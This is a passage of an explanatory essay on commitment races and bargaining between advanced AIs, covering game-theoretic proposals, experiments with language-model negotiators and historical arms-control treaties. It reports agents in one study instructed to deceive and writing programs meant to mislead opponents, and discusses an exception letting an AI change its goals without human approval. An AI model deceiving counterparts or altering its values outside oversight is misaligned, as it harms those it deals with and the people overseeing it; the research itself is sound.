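Economists had already studied what happens when both sides try to commit at once. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, Vincent Crawford (1982) modelled two bargainers who try to bind themselves to demands at the same time. Each learns only afterwards how much it would lose by backing down, and can't show this to the other. If both would lose a lot, both stand firm and the talks fail. Crawford found that rational bargainers may take this risk even though neither knows anything the other doesn't when they make their demands.

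Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) reached a starker result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. In their model, trying to commit slightly lowers a side's payoff and succeeds with probability q. A side that tries and fails can still accept the other side's demand.

Suppose the prize is worth 1, q is 0.9, and two flexible sides would split the prize equally. If B tries to bind itself to demand everything, A gets nothing whenever B succeeds, so A's choice matters only in the one case in ten when B fails. A then gets 0.5 if it has stayed flexible, but expects 0.95 if it has also tried to bind itself to demand everything, so A tries too. When both sides try, each expects less than 0.1 overall, and the talks fail 81 per cent of the time.

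A more modest demand does not solve the problem. If B demanded only 0.6, A would do better to stay flexible and take 0.4, but then B would have a reason to demand more. Ellingsen and Miettinen proved that, if each attempt to commit succeeds with probability q, conflict occurs with probability q² in the only outcome that survives when the players rule out every strategy that is certainly worse than another. More reliable commitments therefore make conflict more likely, raising the risk from 25 per cent when half of all attempts work to 98 per cent when 99 per cent of them do. If attempts never fail, one side may take everything while the other gives up without trying to commit, but an outcome with a high risk of conflict is also possible.

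Both sides in this model commit blindly, whereas AIs might be able to read each other's programs and make their demands depend on what they find. They could still clash, as *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows with two AI assistants, A and B, that have to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, both get nothing.

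Suppose A expects B's program to choose slot 2 unless A's program is the fixed instruction "always slot 1", in which case B's program will choose slot 1. A's best option is then to submit that fixed instruction. If B expects the same of A with the slots swapped, it submits "always slot 2", and they never meet. Each program could have read the other, but neither contained an instruction to respond to what it read.

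### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a way to resist unfair demands without always fighting over them. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains the rule for a game in which A proposes a split and B can only accept or refuse. B decides what split it considers fair. If A offers B less than that, B accepts with a probability chosen so that A can expect slightly less than it would have got from the fair split.

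Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, B thinks 50 each is fair, and both get nothing if B refuses A's offer. If A offers 40 and would keep 60, B accepts with a probability just under 50/60, or about 83 per cent. A's expected share is then just under 50, slightly less than it would get by offering an even split.

| A's offer to B | Chance that B accepts | What B expects |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 83% | 33 |
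| 30 | 71% | 21 |
| 20 | 63% | 13 |
| 10 | 56% | 6 |

A expects just under 50 in every row, so it gains nothing by making an unfair offer. Committing to the offer beforehand doesn't help either, because B refuses just as often. Yudkowsky therefore argued that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments.

B could also deter A by refusing every offer below 50, but a low offer may be an honest mistake, and the probabilistic rule reduces the loss from such mistakes. Suppose each side thinks it deserves 55, and A offers 45. B thinks A deserves only 45, but A would keep 55, so B accepts with a probability just under 45/55, or 82 per cent. With this modest disagreement, they lose about 18 per cent of the total on average, instead of all of it. They would lose a third if each thought it deserved 60, and 57 per cent if each thought it deserved 70.

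For superintelligences, however, an average loss of 18 per cent could mean an 18 per cent chance of war. B must also be willing to fight it when its random draw comes up "refuse", even though B would prefer 45 to nothing. So the policy is also a commitment, and it deters A only if A knows about it and believes it before making an offer.

### Doubts about the refusal policy

Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational AIs would probably handle these situations gracefully, but was not confident that people would build AIs that were rational in this sense. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009. He did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one simple game into a general theory of decisions, and was unsure whether a good solution existed even in theory. Yudkowsky replied that he had described properties a solution would need, but had not claimed to know how to derive one.

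DiGiovanni made a more specific criticism in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. A policy of rejecting unfair demands prevents conflict if nearly every AI adopts it, or if the other side takes it into account when choosing its demand. But B chose this policy without waiting to see what A would do, because it did not want A to exploit it. A could reason the same way and bind itself to demand 70 without considering B's policy.

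Such a demand isn't necessarily stupid, because risking a war can look like a good bet beforehand. With the chicken payoffs above, daring is the better choice for a driver who thinks the other is more than 5/6 likely to swerve. If both put the probability at 90 per cent, each expects 3.6 from daring and 2.8 from swerving, so both dare and crash.

DiGiovanni doubts that a superintelligence's competence in other areas, such as engine design, would carry over to choosing the best bargaining policy. An AI could gain enough power to enter a high-stakes negotiation without being equally good at bargaining, especially if it were under pressure to commit early.

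Yudkowsky also suggested a procedure for two sides with different ideas of fairness. Each lists fallback outcomes in which both sides get less and less, with its own payoff falling faster. A side that thinks 100 each is fair, for example, might next accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98. Unless one side's idea of fairness is extreme, the two lists should meet at an outcome that wastes some value but avoids war. Neither side gains by starting with a more selfish idea of fairness.

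DiGiovanni objected that one side might refuse to take part. Suppose A is confident that B would back down if the only alternative were war. Because the procedure would remove B's fear of war, B might demand more, so A declines. B could promise not to raise its demand if A takes part. But A would find this promise hard to check, because A would have to know what B would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

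Another proposed solution is updatelessness, following the plan one would have chosen before learning certain facts. When an updateless AI learns that its rival has thrown out the steering wheel, it doesn't have to swerve, so it has less reason to throw out its own first. It can keep thinking and do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as one by an AI that had considered only its own fair rule. But if both AIs ignore what they learn about each other's demands, they are again playing chicken without seeing each other. Each still drives straight if it originally thought the other was likely enough to swerve, and nothing ensures that they started with the same beliefs.

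A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) don't need to hurry to commit. An ASI only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, and it can decide when to look, so it has time to choose a demand that will probably be compatible with the other side's. If the two demands still overlap slightly, the post proposes graded penalties.

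In the post's example, A and B each claim 51 per cent of a pie. Each lets the other have at most 49 per cent, and destroys another half point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51. They first cut each other from 50 to 49. Each is now two points short, so each destroys another point, which leaves both further short, and so on. The cuts get smaller until both end up with 47, so six points of the pie are destroyed because their claims overlapped by two.

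The extra penalty discourages reckless claims. Without it, B could claim 70, hoping A would claim only 30, and still get 49 if A claimed 51. With it, B would get 28 and A 9. But the penalties can be harsh. If both claimed 55, they would lose 30 per cent of the pie, compared with an average loss of 18 per cent under Yudkowsky's rule. If both claimed two-thirds, they would lose all of it.

Within days, the post's author found what might be a fatal flaw. Suppose B turns itself into the equivalent of a rock with an ultimatum without knowing how A treats such rocks. A then loses by standing firm, and giving in does not encourage B, because B did not consider A's policy when it chose. A should therefore make an exception for such rocks. But if AIs make this exception, the ones that turn into rocks without considering how others treat rocks do best, and the race may start again. The author now claims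 only that graded penalties would stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

### Making a failed negotiation less harmful

Another approach is to limit the damage if demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents will bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as the original bargaining would have, whatever its outcome.

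Suppose A and B each send a delegate to play the game of chicken above, and they agree to make one change to the delegates' orders. The delegates will make the same demands as before, but if both dare, they will hold a limited contest worth −2 to each side instead of a war worth −9. A and B need not agree about what is fair or how likely a clash is. If the delegates would have reached a deal, they still reach it, and if they would have gone to war, both sides are better off.

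Delegates that know a clash will be mild have less reason to avoid one, so it is difficult to get them to bargain as before. Chicken has an equilibrium in which each side chooses at random, daring with a probability of 1/6 if a clash is worth −9 and 2/5 if it is worth −2. Making the clash milder therefore raises the chance of one from about 3 to 16 per cent and lowers each side's expected payoff from 2.67 to 2.2. If the delegates still dared with a probability of 1/6 when the clash was worth −2, each side would expect 2.86. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach, A and B achieve this by giving the delegates different goals, so that they treat the limited contest as if it were as bad as a war.

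An AI could also adopt a surrogate goal, which the Center on Long-Term Risk describes as a new goal meant to draw threats away from the things the AI originally cared about. For example, A could come to care about a worthless statue as much as it cares about its power stations. If the statue is easier to destroy, B will threaten it instead. A gives in as often as it would have before, so B loses no bargaining power. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, the power stations survive.

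But A might make a more aggressive demand if it expects a failed negotiation to do little harm, just as insured drivers may take more risks. B could foresee this and refuse to cooperate, which is the same problem DiGiovanni found in Yudkowsky's list of fallbacks. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still working out what B should require. One possibility is that A's demand must not depend on whether B takes part, and another is that it must not depend on whether A expects B to take part.

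### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues applied safe Pareto improvements to programs that read each other's code. Each side submits a renegotiation program, which contains a default program that makes whatever demand its owner chooses. If both sides have submitted renegotiation programs, each program works out what the two defaults would do. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the meeting example, one default demands slot 1 and the other demands slot 2, but both programs could propose slot 3 as a fallback, which gives each side a payoff of 1 instead of nothing.

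DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that A does at least as well by submitting a program that is willing to renegotiate as by submitting one that is not, if A is certain that B will not punish it for doing so. If the programs fail to agree on an improvement, the original outcome stands, and if they do agree, neither side is worse off.

The programs could still disagree about which improvement to choose. To reduce this problem, each can name a set of acceptable fallbacks and adjust the set to the program it faces. In chicken, the least that either side gets in any efficient outcome is 1. A can therefore accept any fallback in which B gets exactly 1 and A gets at least 1. B would get 1 even if it gave in completely, so A's offer gives B no reason to bargain harder. If B likewise accepts any fallback in which A gets exactly 1 and B gets at least 1, the only outcome in both sets is the one in which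 each gets 1. They could reach it by both swerving, which gives each of them 3, and then each destroying 2.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this method guarantees each side at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. They also proved that it cannot always guarantee more.

The guarantee is most useful when war is worse than surrender. In chicken, it replaces a payoff of −9 with 1. But in the earlier example of the paperclip and thumbtack makers, war is worth 0.5 to one and 0.3 to the other, while giving up the whole prize is worth nothing. Both already expect more from war than they would be sure to get under the guarantee, so it does not help prevent war.

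The proofs also have demanding conditions. Each side must be able to read the other's program exactly and recognise it as a renegotiation program. Both must submit their programs at the same time and know what every outcome is worth to each of them. Each must be certain that the other will not respond to its extra fallbacks by withdrawing better ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open the case where one side has to move first, in which its willingness to renegotiate might reveal something about its strength.

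### How often such improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, examined a method that doesn't require delegates with altered goals. The two sides first commit to a real action for each result of a token game, in which moves are only symbols, and then play that game. Each side's payoff in the token game is its original payoff multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This doesn't change which choices are best, so both sides should play as they would have played the original game.

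In one example, B has a third option in chicken, which is to concede and give A 8 and itself nothing. B would never choose this, because swerving always gives it more. But if A can pay B, both can benefit from the larger total. They agree to replace every original payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5:

| | B says "swerve" | B says "dare" |
|---|---|---|
| A says "swerve" | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| A says "dare" | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |

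If A says "dare" and B says "swerve", both do as they said, and A gives B 3 of the 8 it receives. If both say "dare", they draw lots to decide whether they really crash or both swerve, with odds that make the average payoff −2. This is as mild as the limited contest, but each side still dares with probability only 1/6, because the payoffs for swerving have risen too.

Not every game can be improved in this way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that an improvement with payments exists if the players would never reach the largest possible total by default. If they might reach it, an improvement exists only if one side always gets the same payoff when they do, and that payoff is either the best or the worst of several it could get. Ordinary chicken doesn't meet this condition, because every result except the crash gives a total of 6, of which each side can get 1, 3 or 5. Negotiations over a fixed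 prize have a similar structure, so this method might not help with the treaties that need it most.

An outsider can make an improvement possible in such cases by buying a promise from A and B before the game. They promise that if both say "dare", they will instead choose a peaceful outcome worth 6 in total and pay the outsider 24. That leaves them with −18, which they split equally, so each gets −9, the same as in a crash. If the outsider expects each side to dare with a probability of 1/6, the promise is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and A and B can share that sum whatever happens.

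This method works in nearly every game in which the total payoff is not fixed. But the outsider profits when both sides dare, so it must be unable to influence them. When the systems first meet, there might be no suitable outsider, or none strong enough to collect the debt.

To test how widely the different methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments offered improvements much more often than earlier methods, and larger ones. If the players also ruled out any option that was certainly worse than a random mixture of others, improvements became between 11 and 53 per cent more common, depending on the method. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the players could also argue about how to redistribute the gain. The games had random payoffs,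 and real treaty negotiations may be very different.

### How AIs could lose the option

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks they or their developers could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult people.

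The order in which an AI makes its commitments may also matter. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal before choosing its demands has a reason to keep them moderate, because it cares about what the other side might destroy. An AI that fixed its demands first, knowing that it would later divert any threats to something worthless, would have less reason to be moderate, and its rival might refuse to cooperate. The two AIs could then be unable to use surrogate goals when they met, however quickly they could think.

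The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to write a checklist of such mistakes and to test when AI models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. It warns that trying to prevent these mistakes could backfire, for instance by making AIs delay the commitments that safe Pareto improvements require. Its researchers have found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given a lot of background material.

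## What experiments with current AI agents show

Language models already negotiate with one another, so researchers can measure how quickly they reach agreement and what terms they accept. Stronger models than those in the experiments below existed by October 2026, and none of the models tested was close to superintelligent, so later models may not fail where these did. The most useful results come from experiments that keep the model the same and change its information or the rules of the game.

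### Bargaining against a clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of identical models negotiate several issues in a job contract, such as salary, holidays and start date. One agent played the hiring manager and the other the candidate. Each had a private table of what every option was worth to it. Their interests clashed on some issues and matched on others, and they could also gain by trading concessions. At each turn, an agent could propose a contract, accept the other's latest proposal, or walk away with a fallback payoff.

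The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate speech, the simulation deducted time for each message at a rate of 150 words a minute, and both agents were told this. Neither had a clock. One version gave them the time limit only at the start, while the other also gave them the number of seconds remaining at every turn.

Agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4 per cent) when they knew only the initial time limit and in 97 of 300 (32 per cent) when they saw the time left. In both versions, they used about 630 words per negotiation, or just over four minutes of speech. The countdown hardly changed the value of the offers, but the odds that an agent would accept an offer of a given value were more than six times as high with it.

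When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a length of time, pairs of agents running the same model closed 98 to 100 per cent of their deals, and every failure came from an agent that chose to walk away. Five messages of average length take about three minutes to speak, so even the shortest time limit probably left enough time for a deal.

Negotiations went faster without the speech delay. The countdown raised the share of pairs that closed a deal from 1 to 84 per cent when they had 30 seconds to negotiate, and from 83 to 96 per cent when they had 60 seconds. With two minutes or more, nearly every pair closed a deal with or without the countdown. So these agents could settle a contract with several issues in about a minute. But this was much easier than making a treaty, because each agent had an exact table of its own payoffs, and accepting an offer ended the game, with nothing left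 to verify or carry out.

Other models varied widely. These are the percentages of deals they closed with the speech delay, averaged over the three time limits:

| Model | Knew only the starting limit | Saw the time left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 31.3 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
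| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (three settings) | 0.0 | 0.0 to 3.7 |

The improvement was statistically significant in only five of the ten configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed so few deals that Sehgal and colleagues suspect it had trouble with the negotiation itself. In a second, harder business scenario, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed no deals without the countdown and at most 5 per cent with it.

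Longer reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers, sometimes made things worse. GPT-5 generated so much of it that a negotiation averaged only about 2.5 messages before time ran out. The same reasoning would take less time on faster hardware, but an AI that used the extra speed to reason more before each offer could still miss a deadline.

In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues ran further tests to find out why the countdown helped, including whether the agents had simply forgotten the deadline. Repeating the original limit at every turn did not help GPT-5-mini, and raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's closure rate only from 2 to 7 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the countdown in the same set of tests.

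They also instructed the agents to estimate the time left for themselves before each move. The percentage of deals closed was then:

| Model | Knew only the starting limit | Saw the time left | Estimated the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2 | 24 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 70 | 56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16 | 35 | 14 |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest could therefore work within the deadline but usually didn't unless prompted. In an earlier test, a repeated warning to act urgently, without a number, also helped this model more than the countdown did. GPT-5-mini performed worse because of having to estimate the time, even without the speech delay. It closed between 21 and 60 per cent of its deals under that condition, depending on the limit, compared with at least 95 per cent when it was given only the starting limit.

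People often settle close to a deadline, but this study had no human participants, so it can't show whether they would have done better. An AI negotiating a treaty could consult a clock, so this weakness is little evidence about superintelligence. It does show that an agent capable of reaching a good deal can still fail to accept one in time.

### How good the quick deals are

Agents may also agree quickly because they do not look for anything better. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market where AI assistants shop for consumers and other agents represent competing businesses. All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good offer. Results also became much worse as the market grew. An agent that accepts whatever comes first may look just as decisive as the rational agent in Rubinstein's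 model, which accepts the first offer because it has worked out that waiting would gain it nothing.

Albayaydh and Zhao measured how much value such agreements waste. In their basic task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods X and Y. The first agent values each unit of X at 2 and each unit of Y at 1, and the second agent's values are the reverse. If each takes all of the good it values more, their combined value is 400. If they split both goods equally, it is 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum.

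Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with each of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. After correcting for deals their software failed to recognise, they found that both models reached agreement more than 90 per cent of the time in free conversation. But those agreements captured only about 75 per cent of the possible value, no more than an equal split would.

A fixed format for offers and replies raised the agreement rate to 100 per cent for both Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B. It raised the value captured to 84 per cent for Llama 4 Scout but barely changed it for Llama 3.1 8B. Software that checked each message against the rules made the results more consistent. These models are much too weak to show what a superintelligence would miss, but the results show why the speed or frequency of agreement is a poor measure of success.

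Albayaydh and Zhao also tested whether agents are honest when honesty is in their interest. Three agents bid for an item worth 90, 65 and 40 to them. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, a rule under which no bidder can gain by misstating its value. The agent that valued the item most won all 30 auctions with each model. With Llama 4 Scout, it bid 90 every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, it bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. So a rule that makes honesty the best policy reliably produces honest behaviour only if the agents recognise this and act on it, which a superintelligence presumably would.

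In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and all three had to accept exactly the same assignment within six rounds. They agreed in only one of 24 trials. A flaw in the setup also ruled out the comparison that Albayaydh and Zhao had planned. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether treaties become harder to reach with more parties.

### Who gets the better terms

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a large competition between agents following instructions that people had submitted. Agents with warmer instructions tended to do better overall. Agents with more dominant instructions won better terms when they reached a deal, but they did not reach significantly more deals or create more value for the two sides to share.

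Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters when AI agents trade real goods. In December 2025, the company, which develops the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees an agent each to buy and sell their belongings. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, with no fixed procedure and no need for human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

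Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, and people exchanged the goods only in this one. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

For the same item, sellers represented by Opus received $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. In one case, one seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

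The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This was a pilot among volunteers from one company, and the survey measured only what people noticed about the agents' work. Still, the pilot suggests that a more capable AI could gain a larger share through better bargaining, even without a stronger military position.

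The participants carried out the deals by bringing in the snowboards, books and ping-pong balls that their agents had traded. Anthropic had assured everyone beforehand that the exchanges would take place, so the agents did not need to make their own promises credible.

### Cooperation when the rules enforce it

Whether agents cooperate with and without enforcement is the subject of work by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They had language models play four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, although everyone would do better if all cooperated:

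- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the earlier table.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets its own price plus $2, and the other gets that same lower price minus $2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust more money to a partner while the partner decides whether to share the returns.
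- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally among them.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. When the models played the plain games once, all the newer ones defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

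Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember recent rounds. Under reputation, players change partners but can see what each partner did before. A mediator is a trusted program that plays for everyone who hands it control. It could, for example, cooperate if both players hand over control and defect if only one does. A contract transfers points between players according to what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract could make a player who defects against a cooperator give the cooperator 2 points. Defecting would then earn 1 point and cooperating would earn 2, whatever the other player did.

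Each model designed and proposed a mediator or contract, and the models then voted on which to use. They could still keep control of their own moves or reject the winning contract.

The table gives the average payoff across all four games, on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens in a simulated population where the more successful models become more common:

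| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that suitable versions of all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under each of them, so the large differences in the table depend on how the models behaved as well as on what the rules made possible.

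Reputation worked badly partly because the models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often kept control of their moves when they should have let the mediator play for them. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

The last column is the most relevant to stronger AIs. Without any mechanism, selection for high scores removed what little cooperation there was. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, it eliminated the models that handled the mechanism badly, and the remaining ones cooperated almost fully. Perhaps more capable agents would therefore cooperate more when the rules reward it. But the simulation only changed how common the existing models were, so it can't show whether a more intelligent agent would find a way to cheat.

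Contracts also did not always produce fair terms. In the public goods game, everyone gets 1 if all defect and 1.5 if all cooperate. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only about 0.85, less than if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged about 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes "overly nice". Its results varied widely between runs, so the exact figure means little. Still, an enforceable agreement can be bad for a party that accepts poor terms.

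In all these games, the experimenters enforced the agreements. Their software transferred the points that a contract required and made the mediator's moves, and no player could hide a weapon or seize the computer that ran the game. The results suggest that today's models can often design and accept a useful agreement if something else makes it binding. The games did not test whether rival AIs could make an agreement binding themselves.

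### Programs that read each other

AIs could enforce an agreement without outside help by acting through programs that can read each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether language models understand such programs. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperated.

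The best model, o4-mini, predicted correctly 88 per cent of the time when the code contained no comments or informative class names. Its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent when meaningless strings replaced all the names, so it was not just recognising familiar names. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

An error rate of 12 to 16 per cent would be too high for some treaties. In the earlier example where betrayal would destroy A, A could accept a risk of only about 8 per cent. The comparison is rough, because some of the errors must have been cooperative programs that the model mistook for defectors. But the programs were also short, with nothing hidden, and so much easier to understand than another AI would be.

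Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of a game and could read its opponent's code. The agents then saw the results and their opponent's code, and could write new programs. They repeated this ten times in each run, with ten runs for each pairing.

Some agents were instructed only to maximise their score, others were also told to avoid deception and exploitation, and a third group was allowed to deceive whenever it helped. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point by taking a coin of its own colour, but loses 2 when the opponent takes a coin of that colour.

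The deceptive agents wrote more programs designed to exploit a weakness, and only they regularly wrote programs meant to mislead. But they did not score much higher than their opponents. The agents that had to avoid exploitation lost only a moderate number of points to the other two groups, because they often wrote defences against what they had seen in their opponents' code.

The programs also read each other's code much less after the first of the ten matches. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and moved towards versions of tit for tat, which needs only a record of past moves. These games therefore don't show that reading code can replace the threat of later punishment, which it would have to do for Fearon's gunslingers.

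Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which higher-scoring agents became more common, to find out which instructions would succeed in the long run. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of agents that avoided exploitation and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, and the starting mix determined which prevailed.

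They call these results approximate program equilibria. A true program equilibrium has to withstand every program a player might submit, but this simulation compared only three sets of instructions, so an agent with a new strategy might upset any of the stable populations.

The experimenters also guaranteed that the code each agent saw was the code that ran, which two superintelligences would have to establish for themselves.

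## How this compares with human diplomacy

Some of the agents in these experiments settled a contract in about a minute, while governments can take many years to agree on a treaty. Governments spend much of that time on things other than working out the terms.

| Treaty | From first talks to signature | From signature to entry into force | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1955 to 1963 | 2 months | Dispute over inspections |
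| INF Treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles | 1981 to 1987 | 6 months | Political standoff, followed by three years of destroying missiles |
| Law of the Sea Convention | 1973 to 1982 | Nearly 12 years | Number of parties, then objections from industrialised states |

### Ten days of talks after eight years of deadlock

The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, efforts to negotiate a ban began in May 1955, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the final text in ten days in July 1963.

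Most of the delay came from a dispute about verification. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet Union would allow at most three inspections a year, while the United States eventually said it could accept seven. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* adds that inspections might have exposed the Soviet Union's vastly exaggerated claims about how many nuclear weapons it could deliver. Faster negotiators would have had the same problem, because inspections hurt a side that is bluffing about its strength.

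The final talks went quickly because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, suggested leaving out underground tests. Both sides agreed that they could already detect the other kinds without inspections. Kimball and Boese recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that the American and British leaders had already proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. So the two sides took nearly two years to accept a kind of deal they already knew about.

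The test ban left out underground tests, and President Kennedy promised American military leaders an aggressive programme of them to win their support. Governments did not complete a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996. Two AIs might likewise agree within seconds to limit the activities they can already observe in each other, and then compete harder in everything else.

The nuclear powers had also tried something quicker than a treaty. From November 1958, all three stopped testing based on public statements, without inspections. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. The United States followed within about two weeks.

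### Six years of talks and three years of dismantling

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Formal talks opened on 30 November 1981. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the Soviet Union walked out two years later, as the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. The talks resumed only in March 1985. In October 1986, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in principle. The United States presented a draft treaty the following March, and the two leaders signed the treaty in December 1987.

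Finding the terms was again not the main difficulty. During the first two years of talks, the United States already preferred the "zero option" of eliminating the intermediate-range missiles altogether, and the final treaty eliminated both these and shorter-range missiles. In between, each side waited to see whether the other would give way, much like the bargainers who prove their strength by holding out.

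Signing the INF Treaty did not immediately make anyone safer, because the parties still had to carry it out. Menzel lists five additional documents needed to do so, one of which the parties signed a year after the treaty. The United States also needed an agreement with the five allies that hosted its missile bases. The two sides had to destroy 2,692 missiles, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Harahan (2019) records in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that the Soviet Union eliminated the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991, with American inspectors present.

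The process took about nine and a half years. The break in the talks, ratification and the destruction of the missiles account for roughly half. An AI that needed no time to think could have shortened the other half, but only if its government and the other side were ready to settle.

### Nine years to write rules for the oceans

The Law of the Sea conference had a much harder problem, because more than 160 states were negotiating over fishing, shipping, pollution, seabed mining and the limits of each country's waters. Treves, in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, explains that they started without a draft and tried to decide everything by consensus. They treated the convention as a package, so a state could accept some rules it disliked because it gained more from others.

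Here the negotiators did have to invent new terms. Many states wanted to control the sea up to 12 miles from their coasts, which would have put more than 100 international straits under national control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted their ships, submarines and aircraft to pass freely. The coastal states wanted to allow only "innocent passage", under which submarines must surface and aircraft have no right to fly over. The compromise, called transit passage, gave the naval powers the movement they wanted and left the coastal states in control of the straits in most other respects. Superintelligent AIs could presumably find such a trade much faster than people did.

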